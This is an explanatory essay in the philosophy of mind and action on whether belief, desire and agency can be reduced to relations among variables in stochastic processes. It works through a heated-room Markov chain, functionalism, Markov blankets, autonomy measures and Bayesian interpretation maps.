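# Can agency and intention be reduced to relations between variables in a stochastic process?

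## The two kinds of description and what a reduction would have to do

Agency is the capacity to act. People usually explain an agent's actions by what it believes, wants and intends, and a description in those terms is called an intentional description. A stochastic process is a family of random variables indexed by time, with a joint probability distribution over their values. Many systems can be described in both ways. An observer who sees a mouse between a cat and a piece of cheese can predict the mouse's path by supposing that it wants the cheese and has noticed the cat. A second observer could treat the positions of the mouse, cat and cheese as variables and estimate how likely each is to change. The question of reduction is whether the second observer, given enough variables and data, could state every fact that the first one reports. Philosophers have understood "could state" in at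 least four ways, and an argument against reduction in one sense may not rule it out in the others.

### A heated room as a stochastic process

Consider a room that is at any moment cold, in range or hot, a heater that is on or off, and a controller that turns the heater on only when the room is cold. The state of the room at a given moment is a random variable, meaning a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. So is the state of the heater. Time runs in steps, and conditional probabilities link one step to the next. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. Informally, it is how often A holds among the cases in which B holds. Two such numbers drive the example:

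P(in range next | cold now, heater on) = 0.9

P(in range next | in range now, heater off) = 0.7

Otherwise the room ends up cold, so a cold room stays cold with probability 0.1 and a room in range turns cold with probability 0.3. Neither rule leads to the hot state. If an unheated hot room eventually cools, a room that starts hot leaves that state permanently, and in the long run it is always either cold or in range.

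Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them doesn't change the probabilities of the other. For example, if the room is in range now, the chance that it is in range two steps later is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76. If it is cold now, the chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. The current state therefore gives a little information about the state two steps later, but none if you already know the state in between. A process in which the current state always makes the earlier history irrelevant to the future in this way is called a Markov chain.

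Let p be the long-run share of time that the room spends in range. The room must leave that state before it can enter it again, so over a long period it enters and leaves at the same rate. This gives 0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, so p = 0.9/1.2, or 75%. The starting state soon has little effect. If the room starts cold, the probability that it is in range goes from 0 to 0.9, 0.72 and then 0.756, and each step cuts the distance from 0.75 to a fifth.

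The numbers 0.9 and 0.7 describe the room, and the rule "on only when cold" describes the controller. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) separates the two by describing a system by the probabilities of its outputs given its inputs, with no output depending on future inputs. A policy is a rule of this kind for producing outputs from past inputs and outputs. The controller's policy also specifies what it does when the room is hot, although in the long run the room is never hot.

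Nothing in this description refers to a purpose, except perhaps the label "in range". Renaming the three states 1, 2 and 3 would not change any of the calculations above.

### The same room in the language of belief and desire

In the other, shorter description, the controller believes the room is cold, wants it to be in range, believes the heater will warm it, and so switches the heater on. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes a thermostat's behaviour in the same way, attributing to it a perception that the temperature is below 65 degrees, a wish for 65, and a thought about which switch position will bring that about. Bennett argues that thermostats do not deserve this description, but people describe each other this way all the time.

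A belief is a state that represents how things are, truly or falsely. *Intentional agency* (O'Brien, 2019) characterises a desire as a state whose primary function is to represent a way things could be and to motivate behaviour that would make them so. An intention is closer to a settled plan. A person may want both to go out and to stay in, but someone who intends to go out has stopped weighing the options, at least for now, and started preparing to go.

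All three states are about something. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano made this feature, which philosophers call intentionality, central to the study of mind. The word is misleading, because a belief has intentionality even if nobody intends anything by it. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, capitalised the word to keep the two senses apart. He also gave a linguistic test for intentionality, which is that swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. A person can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, even though the morning star is Venus. A report that the room is cold a quarter of the time, by contrast, stays true whatever name we use for the room.

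In modern philosophy of action, the standard account of how these states relate to what an agent does comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* recounts, they explained action through intentional action, and intentional action through reasons. Someone who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar does one thing that is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. The reason consists of a desire for a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the movement in the right way. In his early work, having an intention was just having a suitable desire and belief. Most philosophers of action now reject this view of intention, largely because of Michael Bratman's work on planning, and hold that intentions play a role in long-term reasoning that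 no combination of beliefs and desires plays. A reduction that recovered belief and desire would therefore still have to account for intention.

Daniel Dennett treats the choice between descriptions as a choice between strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a system will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the system is rational, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its needs, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs (Dennett 1981, *True Believers*). Between the two is the design stance, which relies on what the parts are for. Dennett's early example was a chess computer. Its opponent could in principle predict its next move by tracing the currents through its circuits, but does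 far better by working out what the best move is.

A stochastic process resembles a physical-stance description in that neither relies on rationality. It differs in how much physical detail it can leave out. The three-state room omits every air molecule, and someone had to decide that three states were enough. Dennett's recipe uses the word "ought" twice, and a reduction has to find something among the probabilities that plays the same role.

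### Translation, and why it failed

The most demanding form of reduction is translation, which requires every sentence about what a system believes or wants to have the same meaning as some sentence about observable behaviour. The logical behaviourists thought such translation was possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* reports that Carl Hempel took "Paul has a toothache" to abbreviate a list of facts such as "Paul weeps and makes gestures of such and such kinds" and Paul's answer when asked what is wrong. Hempel and Rudolf Carnap derived this view from a general theory of meaning, on which a sentence about temperature likewise means the same as sentences about mercury columns and other instruments.

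A critic can refute a translation with one possible case in which one sentence is true and the other false, and such cases were easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) describes a man called Gene who believes it is going to rain but takes no umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. Paralysed people also feel pain without showing it, but a behaviourist can define pain by what a person would do if able, and specify the disability physically. Hilary Putnam's imaginary "super-super-spartans" are harder to deal with. They suppress every sign of pain by force of will, for ideological reasons, and an exception for them would have to mention their convictions, which are mental states.

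Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had identified the general fault behind these examples in 1957. The belief that it might rain disposes a person to carry an umbrella only if the person wants to stay dry, and the desire to stay dry has that effect only if the person believes it might rain. Any definition of the belief in terms of behaviour must therefore mention the desire, and vice versa, so neither can be defined first.

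A belief alone does not fix the probability of an action. Suppose that people who expect rain and want to stay dry carry an umbrella 95% of the time, and that people who expect rain and do not mind getting wet carry one 5% of the time. The probability that someone who expects rain carries an umbrella could then be anything between 5% and 95%, depending on how many of those who expect rain want to stay dry. Even in a single system, a change in one attributed belief or desire can be offset by changes in the others, so that every prediction stays the same. The heater's controller, for example, switches on in state 1. One observer may say that it believes the room is cold, believes that the switch warms the room, and wants the room in range. Another may say that it believes the room is hot, believes that the switch cools the room, and wants the room in range. The second set of beliefs is false,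 but it makes the same behaviour equally rational.

The argument rules out defining the attitudes one at a time, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some behaviourists, including Gilbert Ryle, had never tried to do that. It leaves open defining beliefs and desires all together, so its conclusion is narrower than the textbook verdict that behaviourism is dead. Dennett made the same observation in 1971 about how we attribute attitudes. He wrote that ascriptions of belief and desire "must be interdependent", and are anchored only by the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that it is well designed.

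### Bridge laws, functional roles and supervenience

A reductionist can make a strong claim without holding that the two kinds of description mean the same thing. On the model associated with the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's laws plus bridge laws, which connect the two vocabularies. A bridge law can connect "water" to "H2O", for example, even though the two terms differ in meaning. In the present case, a bridge law would link a type of belief to a type of condition on a stochastic process, so that a system has the belief if and only if the process meets the condition.

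Someone singing in the rain is not a counterexample to such a law, because the law makes no claim about meaning and may refer to variables inside the head. The law would be refuted if systems that share a belief had no probabilistic property in common that systems without the belief lack. Differences in material alone would not show this. Functionalists have long pointed out that silicon and nerve tissue might support the same mental state, which is a difficulty for laws that mention neurons, but a stochastic process can be described without specifying what its variables are made of. Davidson argued on other grounds, concerning the role of rationality in attributing attitudes, that there are no strict psychophysical laws.

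Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, objected to bridge laws for a different reason. He thought that they follow by deduction once it is clear how theories give meaning to their terms, whereas on the usual account scientists posit them for simplicity. He illustrates this with a detective who tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and what each of them did. The listeners know X only by the part X plays in the story. If they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

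Mental terms, on this view, work like X, Y and Z. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down everything that common sense holds about how mental states relate to stimuli, to movements and to one another, as one long sentence T(belief, desire, …).
2. Replace each mental term with a variable and assert that something satisfies the result: there exist x, y, … such that T(x, y, …). This is the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, and it contains no mental vocabulary.
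3. Define belief, desire and the rest as the first, second and later members of the one set of states that satisfies it.

Because all the terms are defined together, the circularity that Chisholm and Geach found does no harm. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, works through the case of pain. A person is in pain if and only if they are in the first of three internal states, where damage to the body tends to cause the first, and the first tends to cause wincing, moaning and the other two states (in fact a desire for relief and a belief about how to get it). Schlosser adds that a behaviourist can use the same method, provided that the variables for these states range over the physical bases of dispositions, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile. Because the physical basis of a tendency can cause behaviour, this should also help with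 a separate objection, which Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers the most telling. The objection is that if jealousy is just a tendency to jealous behaviour, it cannot cause that behaviour, because nothing causes itself.

Lewis's version is already close to a stochastic process. He suggests that the platitudes of common sense may all have one form: a given combination of mental states and stimuli has a given probability of causing a person to enter certain further mental states and make certain movements. If we leave out causation, this is a table of conditional probabilities, P(next states, movement | present states, stimulus). Putnam had earlier proposed a probabilistic automaton of the same form as a model of the mind, but each state of that automaton was a state of the whole system, whereas Lewis's method allows a person to have many beliefs and desires at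 once. Whether causation can be left out, or recovered from the probabilities, is a separate question.

A definition by role fails if nothing comes close to filling the roles, and it is also in trouble if too many things fill them equally well. In 1972 Lewis held that the terms would then name nothing, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he preferred to say that they refer ambiguously. The heater has this problem. Its sensor has a state that varies with the temperature and can fill the role of the belief that the room is cold. But its desire never changes, so whatever fills that role must always be present and, together with the sensor state, turn the heater on. The wiring and the power supply fit that description equally well. Conditional probabilities can't pick out a quantity that never varies. The method has more information to use in richer systems, whose desires come and go.

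The weakest claim is supervenience, which requires no definitions. Mental facts supervene on facts about a process if the mental facts cannot differ without some difference in the facts about the process. Lewis illustrates this with a picture made of a million dots, each light or dark. Two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in some dot, though many changes to the dots would not affect the symmetry. Lewis counts this as reduction because the picture is nothing beyond its dots, whereas many materialists like supervenience as a way to avoid reductionism. They disagree partly about what "reduction" means. Lewis also argues that supervenience is not a complete account. A million dots have 2 to the power 1,000,000 arrangements, and every set of arrangements counts as a feature, so the number of supervening features is 2 raised to that number. Almost all of them are too irregular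 for anyone to notice or name. People do notice and name beliefs, so some fairly simple rule must pick beliefs out, and defining belief means finding that rule.

To refute supervenience, one would need two systems that are alike in everything the process records but differ in what they believe or want. Such pairs are easy to construct if the process records only numbers. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control unit could also regulate the water in a tank. The probabilities might match exactly, but an observer would attribute a belief about temperature in one case and about water in the other. A defender will reasonably reply that the description should include what the variables measure and what surrounds the system, but this makes the base of the reduction larger than a probability distribution alone. Each of the three stronger claims implies some form of supervenience on whatever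 base it uses, so a counterexample that still held with this larger base would refute them too.

### Being an agent and behaving like one

Two people may agree on every probability in the heated room and still disagree about whether its controller is an agent. McGregor and colleagues set that dispute aside. They ask whether an observer can consistently treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs, and they leave open whether a "true" agent needs something more. They argue that even if thermostats lack some essential ingredient, it is worth knowing in exactly what sense they behave as though they had it. This "as-if" question can be answered mathematically, and they prove that every system fits some attribution of goals and beliefs, even if only a trivial one.

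Dennett's own position moved between the two questions. In 1971 he wrote that calling something an intentional system does not mean that it really has beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to predict it. By 1981 he had dropped this reservation and held that a believer is simply a system for which the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions. Whether the strategy succeeds is then an objective matter, even though adopting it is a choice. Dennett saw that this definition might count too many things as believers. A lectern, too, behaves exactly as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing this belief and desire to it yields no prediction that the observer did not already have.

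Bennett's stricter "unity condition" allows talk of beliefs and desires only where it groups together episodes that nothing else unifies. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, may satisfy it. The heater controller clearly fails, because every episode is a case of one kind of stimulus triggering one kind of movement. Bennett also splits the realist question into whether sentences such as "x believes that P" are ever strictly true and whether there are items in the world called beliefs. In probabilistic terms, someone could accept that the whole pattern of inputs and outputs makes the sentence true and still deny that any single variable inside the system is the belief.

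Most defenders of the standard account of action are stronger realists, who hold that an agent must have internal states that really represent things. Some critics doubt that even this is enough. O'Brien imagines a computer with belief-like and desire-like states in which, given certain information, there is an 80% chance that a built-in desire is suppressed and a 20% chance that it goes on to guide behaviour. The designer has not settled which will happen on a given occasion, and the machine's own states explain its behaviour. O'Brien argues that it is still unclear whether the computer itself controls anything or is just a place where causes and effects occur. Philosophers who analyse action as a causal relation between events reply that the example is too simple, and that a richer psychology, with states that guide a movement as it unfolds, would remove much of the doubt. If they are right,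 what is needed is a more detailed process of the same general kind. Philosophers who think that an agent is a source of action in some further, irreducible sense would have the same doubt about the more detailed process.

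## Picking out the system, its perceptions and its actions

The description of the heated room assigned one variable to the room, another to the heater, and a rule to the controller. A reduction of agency to probabilities can't assume such labels, because it has to derive, among other things, which part is the agent. It has to start with many unlabelled variables and identify which part of the process, if any, is a candidate for having beliefs and goals.

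Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, addresses this problem for multivariate Markov chains, whose state at each step consists of several variables. Biehl defines an agent as an entity that perceives, acts and pursues goals inside a strictly larger system. An entity is anything cohesive enough to be a candidate agent. Biehl defines entities, perceptions and actions in the thesis and leaves goals for later work.

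A standard example of such a chain is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns move across the grid. The best known is the glider, a group of five black cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule is the same for every cell and is defined without reference to gliders, but people watching the grid still see them.

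### Why an entity is a pattern and not a set of variables

The simplest proposal is that an entity is a set of variables, such as a particular block of cells. Biehl tests such proposals against the principle that a definition of "entity" must not rule out anything that some agent is known to do. For example, if some agents are green, a definition that makes all entities blue is wrong. Biehl derives three conditions from this principle.

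- Compositionality: an entity can have several parts, both at one time and across time.
- Degree-of-freedom traversal: an entity can change which variables it occupies, as a glider does when it moves and a living cell does when it exchanges molecules with its surroundings.
- Counterfactual variation: an entity that exists in one possible history of the system may be different in another history, or absent from it.

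A fixed block of cells no longer picks out the glider once the glider leaves it. But a cell's colour at step 1 and its colour at step 2 are different variables, so a set of variables can include some cells at step 1, other cells at step 2, and so on along the glider's path. A set that includes more cells at each step could also follow a growing organism, although Biehl leaves growth, birth, death and replication to future work. No such set can accommodate counterfactual variation. If the grid had started all white, every variable in the set would still exist, with the value "white", but there would be no glider.

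Biehl therefore identifies an entity with a spatiotemporal pattern, which is a set of variables, possibly from several times, with a particular value for each. A pattern occurs in some histories and not in others. A variable defined on the whole grid, such as "the position of the glider, if there is one", would have a value in every history, but one must already know which patterns are gliders to define it.

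There are far too many patterns for all of them to be entities. Two binary variables followed for three time steps give six variables, and each can be 0, 1 or left out of the pattern, which makes 3⁶ − 1 = 728 non-empty patterns. In the Game of Life, half a glider together with half of a distant stationary block is also a pattern, so we need a criterion to distinguish it from a whole glider.

### Measuring whether a pattern holds together

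Biehl's proposal is that every part of an entity makes every other part more probable. A human arm is rarely found without a body, so seeing the arm greatly raises the probability of the rest. A monkey's leg hardly raises the probability of a piece of tree trunk nearby. To turn this into a number, one divides the pattern x into parts and calculates

specific local integration = log₂ [ P(x) / (P(part 1) × P(part 2) × …) ]

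The denominator is the probability the pattern would have if its parts were independent, so a positive result means that the parts occur together more often than independence would allow. The result depends on how the pattern is divided into parts. Biehl therefore takes the smallest value across all possible divisions, calls it the pattern's complete local integration, and counts the pattern as an entity if it is above zero. The minimum is needed because a pattern made of two unrelated things will score well on most divisions, and only the division between the two things shows that they are unrelated.

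If a binary variable starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, the pattern "1 now, 1 next" has probability 1/2. If the two steps were independent, the probability would be 1/4. The ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 1 bit, which is also the minimum because a two-step pattern can be divided in only one way. For three steps, cutting the pattern into two parts gives 1 bit and cutting it into three gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/8)] = 2 bits, so the minimum is still 1 bit. If there is a second such variable, independent of the first, a pattern that covers both can be cut between them. The ratio for that cut is (1/4) / (1/2 × 1/2) = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the two variables count as two things under this measure.

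These results are sensible, but others are less so. The pattern "1 at the first step, 1 at the third" also scores 1 bit, so an entity can vanish for a step and return. In the heated room, once it has settled down, the pattern "in range now, in range next" has probability 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which is less than the 0.5625 that independence would give. It scores about −0.10 bits and is not an entity, while "cold now, in range next" scores about 0.26 bits and is one. With a perfect controller, the room is certain to be in range at every step, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the in-range pattern scores 0 bits, which still does not make it an entity. Successful regulation can remove the statistical dependence between steps that the measure detects.

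Soap bubbles also count as entities by this measure. Half a bubble lasts a fraction of a second and a whole one can last for minutes, so each part of a bubble makes the rest far more probable. Biehl accepts this because the measure is meant to identify things in general, and perception, action and goals are meant to distinguish the agents among them. It is harder to check whether the measure identifies the right things, because the number of ways to divide a pattern grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables already have 203, and three steps of a seven-by-seven Game of Life involve 147 variables, with about 10⁴⁴ combinations of values. Biehl computed the entities only for chains of two binary variables over three steps. The claim that a glider is an entity by this measure is still a conjecture.

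### Markov blankets as a rival boundary

A different approach looks for the boundary of a thing instead of its internal cohesion. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for statistical inference. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between an inside z and an outside s if, as *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) writes the condition,

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

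Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston made this condition central to the free energy principle, the theory that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it were inferring what lies beyond its boundary. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a cell, the blanket would be something like the membrane. If this works, a single condition on probabilities is enough to identify the system, its perceptions and its actions.

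Friston tried the idea in 2013 on a simulation of 128 moving particles. According to Biehl, Friston recorded which particles had come close to each other during the preceding 256 seconds, then treated the eight most interconnected ones as the inside and the particles that interacted with them as the blanket. Biehl points out that the number eight is arbitrary and that the procedure always returns exactly one entity. The procedure also doesn't specify what makes an entity the same one over time. If the links in one cluster weaken while those in another strengthen, the inside can switch to eight different particles from one moment to the next and still count as the same entity.

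*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) raises a more general objection. It distinguishes two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model that shows which variables the modeller can ignore when estimating others. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its world. Pearl's use is well supported but settles few philosophical questions. Friston's could settle some, but it needs strong additional assumptions that the mathematics of Pearl's use does not supply. In the heated room, for example, the past is irrelevant to the future once the present state is given. The present state is therefore a Markov blanket between past and future, but it is not a physical boundary.

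*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two blankets are one construct in two mathematical settings, Pearl's static inference and Friston's processes that change over time. It adds that one can read the free energy principle as a modelling instrument that makes no claim about real boundaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, suggest that the instrumental and realist readings are ends of a continuum. The first reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what follows from finding a blanket. The instrumental reading avoids the objection by giving up the claim that made blankets attractive here, that they show where the agent ends. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) goes further and places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

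Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the assumption that a blanket arises wherever inside and outside have no direct connection. The assumption comes from networks without loops, but organisms and their surroundings affect each other. Suppose a thermostat's circuit stores yesterday's temperature and the walls still hold some of yesterday's heat. The circuit and the walls then carry information about each other that the current sensor reading and heater setting do not contain, even though they are connected only through the sensor and heater. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) accepts that blankets are rare or hard to construct in small systems, but maintains that essentially all large systems have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket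 approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, if the blanket is allowed to be "soft", or slightly leaky.

If almost any large system has a blanket in the relevant sense, as that result implies, then finding one is weak evidence that the system is an agent and gives little help in choosing among many blankets. Defenders can reasonably reply that the principle was always about "things" in general, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* does say that it defines things by stipulation, partly through their blankets. In that case, blankets don't single out agents, and neither does Biehl's measure, which admits the soap bubble.

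### Perception as whatever makes a difference to the system

Once there is a system and an environment, defining perception is easier. The usual model is the sensorimotor loop, also known as the perception-action loop. At each step the system has an internal state m and the environment has a state e, and both states together determine the probabilities of the next m and the next e. Some environmental states differ in ways that make no difference to the system. The model groups them: e and e′ count as the same perception if

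P(next m | m, e) = P(next m | m, e′)

for every present and every next internal state. The controller of the heated room, for example, responds in the same way to a room in range and a hot room, so it has two perceptions, "cold" and "not cold", of a room with three states. Actions in this model are the mirror image, meaning groups of internal states that have the same effect on the environment. If the controller has an indicator light that doesn't affect the room, "heater on, light on" and "heater on, light off" are the same action.

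Biehl proves that one can add these perceptions and actions to the model as separate variables without changing any probability for the system or its environment. These variables capture all the influence that the system and its environment have on each other. The reduction succeeds, but its notion of perception is very thin. It does not distinguish perceiving something from being affected by it, so a stone that warms in the sun counts as perceiving the sun. It also does not allow for mistaken perceptions.

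The sensorimotor loop assumes that the system exists in every history and always occupies the same variables. Neither holds for the glider. In 2014 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer found a way to do without these assumptions for the glider. He first identified the glider by an organisation of cells that keeps re-creating itself, and concluded that it includes a layer of white cells around the black ones. He then considered every possible arrangement of the cells just outside this layer. Some arrangements destroy the glider. Beer grouped the remaining arrangements by the state in which they leave the glider at the next step, so each group represents one difference in the surroundings that affects the glider.

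*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) extends this procedure to any set of entities and to stochastic processes. A pattern already includes its whole future, so one cannot ask how it would have responded to a different environment. Biehl and Polani therefore take all the entities that share a given entity's past up to the present and still exist at the next step, and group them by what they are like at that step. Two environments count as the same perception if they give these groups the same probabilities.

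Biehl's thesis works through a small example with two binary variables. At each step, the pair keeps its values with probability 0.97 and otherwise jumps to one of the three other combinations, each with probability 0.01. Biehl considers two entities that both begin with the lower variable at 1. In the first, the upper variable is 0 at the next two steps, and in the second it is 1. The environment at the start is the upper variable. Counting only the cases in which one of the two entities occurs, the first follows about 99% of the time if the upper variable starts at 0, and the second does if it starts at 1. The entity therefore perceives the starting value of the upper variable.

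The case also exposes a weakness, because entities picked out by complete local integration can overlap. Two entities can share a past, differ at the next step and still both occur in the same history. The groups are then not mutually exclusive, and their probabilities need not add up to 1. Biehl avoided this here by choosing a subset of entities that do exclude each other, but another choice gives slightly different probabilities and, in general, may give different perceptions. The perceptions are unique only if such overlaps are ruled out, and Biehl's entities don't meet that condition.

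### Whether anything is done in a law-governed process

Actions raise an older worry. On a common view, an action is something an agent makes happen, rather than something that happens to it. But in a Markov chain, the transition probabilities determine how likely each next state is, so a pattern inside the chain can't add any influence of its own. It seems to follow that gliders, controllers and people do nothing, and that events just occur where they are.

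Biehl and Polani concede that no entity can make anything happen beyond what the chain's rules already provide for. They look for the difference between acting and being acted on elsewhere, in what the surroundings leave open. People attributed lightning to Zeus when they could neither see nor understand its causes, and stopped when they could predict it. Biehl and Polani turn this dependence on ignorance into an objective condition. An entity acts at a given moment if there is another entity, in another possible history, such that:

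1. both occupy the same variables at that moment;
2. everything around them is exactly the same at that moment;
3. they differ at the next step.

An observer in the surroundings could not then have predicted which of the two steps would follow, since it would be in the same state in both histories. The condition does not require chance, because even in a fully deterministic chain, two entities with matching surroundings can differ internally and take different next steps as a result.

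Ordinarily, saying that someone acted freely implies that the same person could have done something else. The definition conflicts with this because it identifies an entity with its whole life, so whatever does something else in a different history is a different entity. Some philosophers who think of persons as extended through time accept this consequence for independent reasons.

Biehl and Polani prove that, in the sensorimotor loop, actions under this definition occur exactly when the environment's present state leaves some uncertainty about the system's next state. This condition was already in use under the name non-heteronomy, where "heteronomy" comes from the Greek for being ruled by another. Surprisingly, the controller in the heated room never acts by this definition, although it switches the heater and warms the room, because its response depends on the room alone. An isolated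 bit that never changes does act, because its value can't be inferred from anything outside it. Under the loop's own notion of action, which is influence on the environment, the controller acts and the bit does not.

A coin toss that determined the system's next state would also count as an action, because the surroundings would not determine that state. Biehl and Polani hoped that a good definition of entities would exclude such cases, since a random event does not make the other parts of a pattern more probable. In the thesis, however, Biehl found a case in the noisy two-variable chain where two entities have the same present state and the same surroundings, and their next states differ only because of noise, yet both count as acting. Biehl considers several solutions, such as requiring that the entity's present state help to determine its next one, but finds problems with all of them.

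An earlier measure already contains that requirement. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, propose to measure a system's autonomy by the information that its present state gives about its next state, once the history of the environment is known. The remaining uncertainty about the next state then splits into a part that the system's own state resolves and a part that is pure chance. For four simple systems the values, in bits, are:

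| System | Uncertainty about next state, given the environment's history | Resolved by the system's own state (autonomy) | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater controller | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden bit that never changes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh coin toss at every step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unchanging bit with a display | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin no longer qualifies. The hidden bit still does, which fits the close relationship between autonomy and memory that Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, reports for simple systems. The last row shows how the measure can fail when a system affects its surroundings. The bit itself is unchanged, but a display outside it now records its value. That value can be read from the environment's history, so the measured autonomy falls to zero. Bertschinger and colleagues say that the measure works well when the system cannot influence its environment, but few agents meet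 that condition. Under Biehl and Polani's definition, the same display would stop the bit from acting, and nothing would ever act in a deterministic world where every inner state left some trace outside.

The measure also takes the division between system and environment as given, so it can't replace the search for entities. But it suggests a better answer to the worry about laws than unpredictability does. A transition rule specifies how the next state depends on the present ones, so it isn't a further cause competing with them. In some processes, what happens next depends heavily on the state of one part and only a little on the rest. In that sense, a part of a law-governed process can contribute to what it does next. Philosophers who think the agent disappears from any such account will not accept this as action. The hidden bit is a good example for them, since it completely determines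 its own future but does nothing that anyone would call acting. Biehl expects the missing ingredient to be goals, which would require an entity's actions to suit its perceptions, and the hidden bit has no perceptions.

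## Beliefs as probability distributions assigned to internal states

A definition of belief in terms of probabilities has to allow for false beliefs, even though perceptions in the sensorimotor loop cannot be mistaken.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask which beliefs an observer can sensibly attribute to a system. The observer chooses a hidden variable, such as the bias of a coin, and a function, called the interpretation map, that assigns to each internal state of the system a probability distribution over that variable. According to this observer, the distribution is what the system believes in that state. When an input changes the system's state, the attributed belief changes too. The map is consistent only if the new belief is always the one Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who held the old belief and then learned the input.

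### The consistency condition

Bayes' rule is a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose you think a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely. You then see it land heads. That result was four times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the first is now four times as likely as the second. In general, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

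Virgo, Biehl and McGregor call a system that receives inputs a machine. It has a set of internal states and, for each state m and input s, a probability of moving to each next state m′. The observer adds two things:

- B(h | m), the interpretation map, which is the probability that the machine in state m assigns to hypothesis h;
- L(s | h), the model, which is the probability of input s if h is true.

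With finitely many states, inputs and hypotheses, the interpretation is consistent if the following equation holds for every h whenever input s can take the machine from m to m′:

B(h | m) × L(s | h) = E(s | m) × B(h | m′)

Here E(s | m) is the sum of B(h | m) × L(s | h) over all hypotheses h, which is the probability of input s under the beliefs assigned to state m. If E(s | m) is above zero, dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule.

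Statisticians use this equation to find a simple rule for updating a given family of beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor instead start with the update rule and look for beliefs that it could be updating. They prove that if the equation holds at every single step of a deterministic machine, then after any run of inputs the attributed belief is the same as if a reasoner had conditioned the initial belief on the whole run at once.

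A more general version of the condition covers hidden variables that change over time. Suppose someone sees that the heated room is cold and starts a clock that counts steps. An observer could map the clock's successive readings to the probabilities that a room that starts cold is in range at each step: 0, 0.9, 0.72 and so on. This interpretation is consistent, even though nothing connects the clock to the room.

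### One counter with two beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor discuss a machine that counts how often it has received each of two inputs, which we can call heads and tails. Suppose it has counted 3 heads and 1 tail.

One observer interprets the machine as estimating a coin's unknown bias h, starting with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Because h can take any value in this range, the belief is a density, a curve with probabilities given by the area under it. After 3 heads and 1 tail, the density is 20h³(1 − h), and under this belief the probability of heads on the next flip is 4/6. If heads comes up, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h and divides it by 4/6, which gives 30h⁴(1 − h). The map assigns this same density to the count of 4 heads and 1 tail.

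A second observer interprets the machine as deciding whether the bias is 0.8 or 0.2, having started with both equally likely. (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor use 0.75 and 0.25.) A particular sequence of 3 heads and 1 tail has probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024 under the first bias and 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 under the second. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 for 0.8, and the machine expects heads next with probability (16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.76. Another head multiplies the odds by four and a tail divides them by four, which again matches the belief the map assigns to the new count.

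| Count | Any bias possible: probability of heads next | Bias 0.8 or 0.2: odds for 0.8 | Bias 0.8 or 0.2: probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.67 | 16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 0.71 | 64 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 0.57 | 4 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 30 heads, 28 tails | 0.52 | 16 to 1 | 0.76 |

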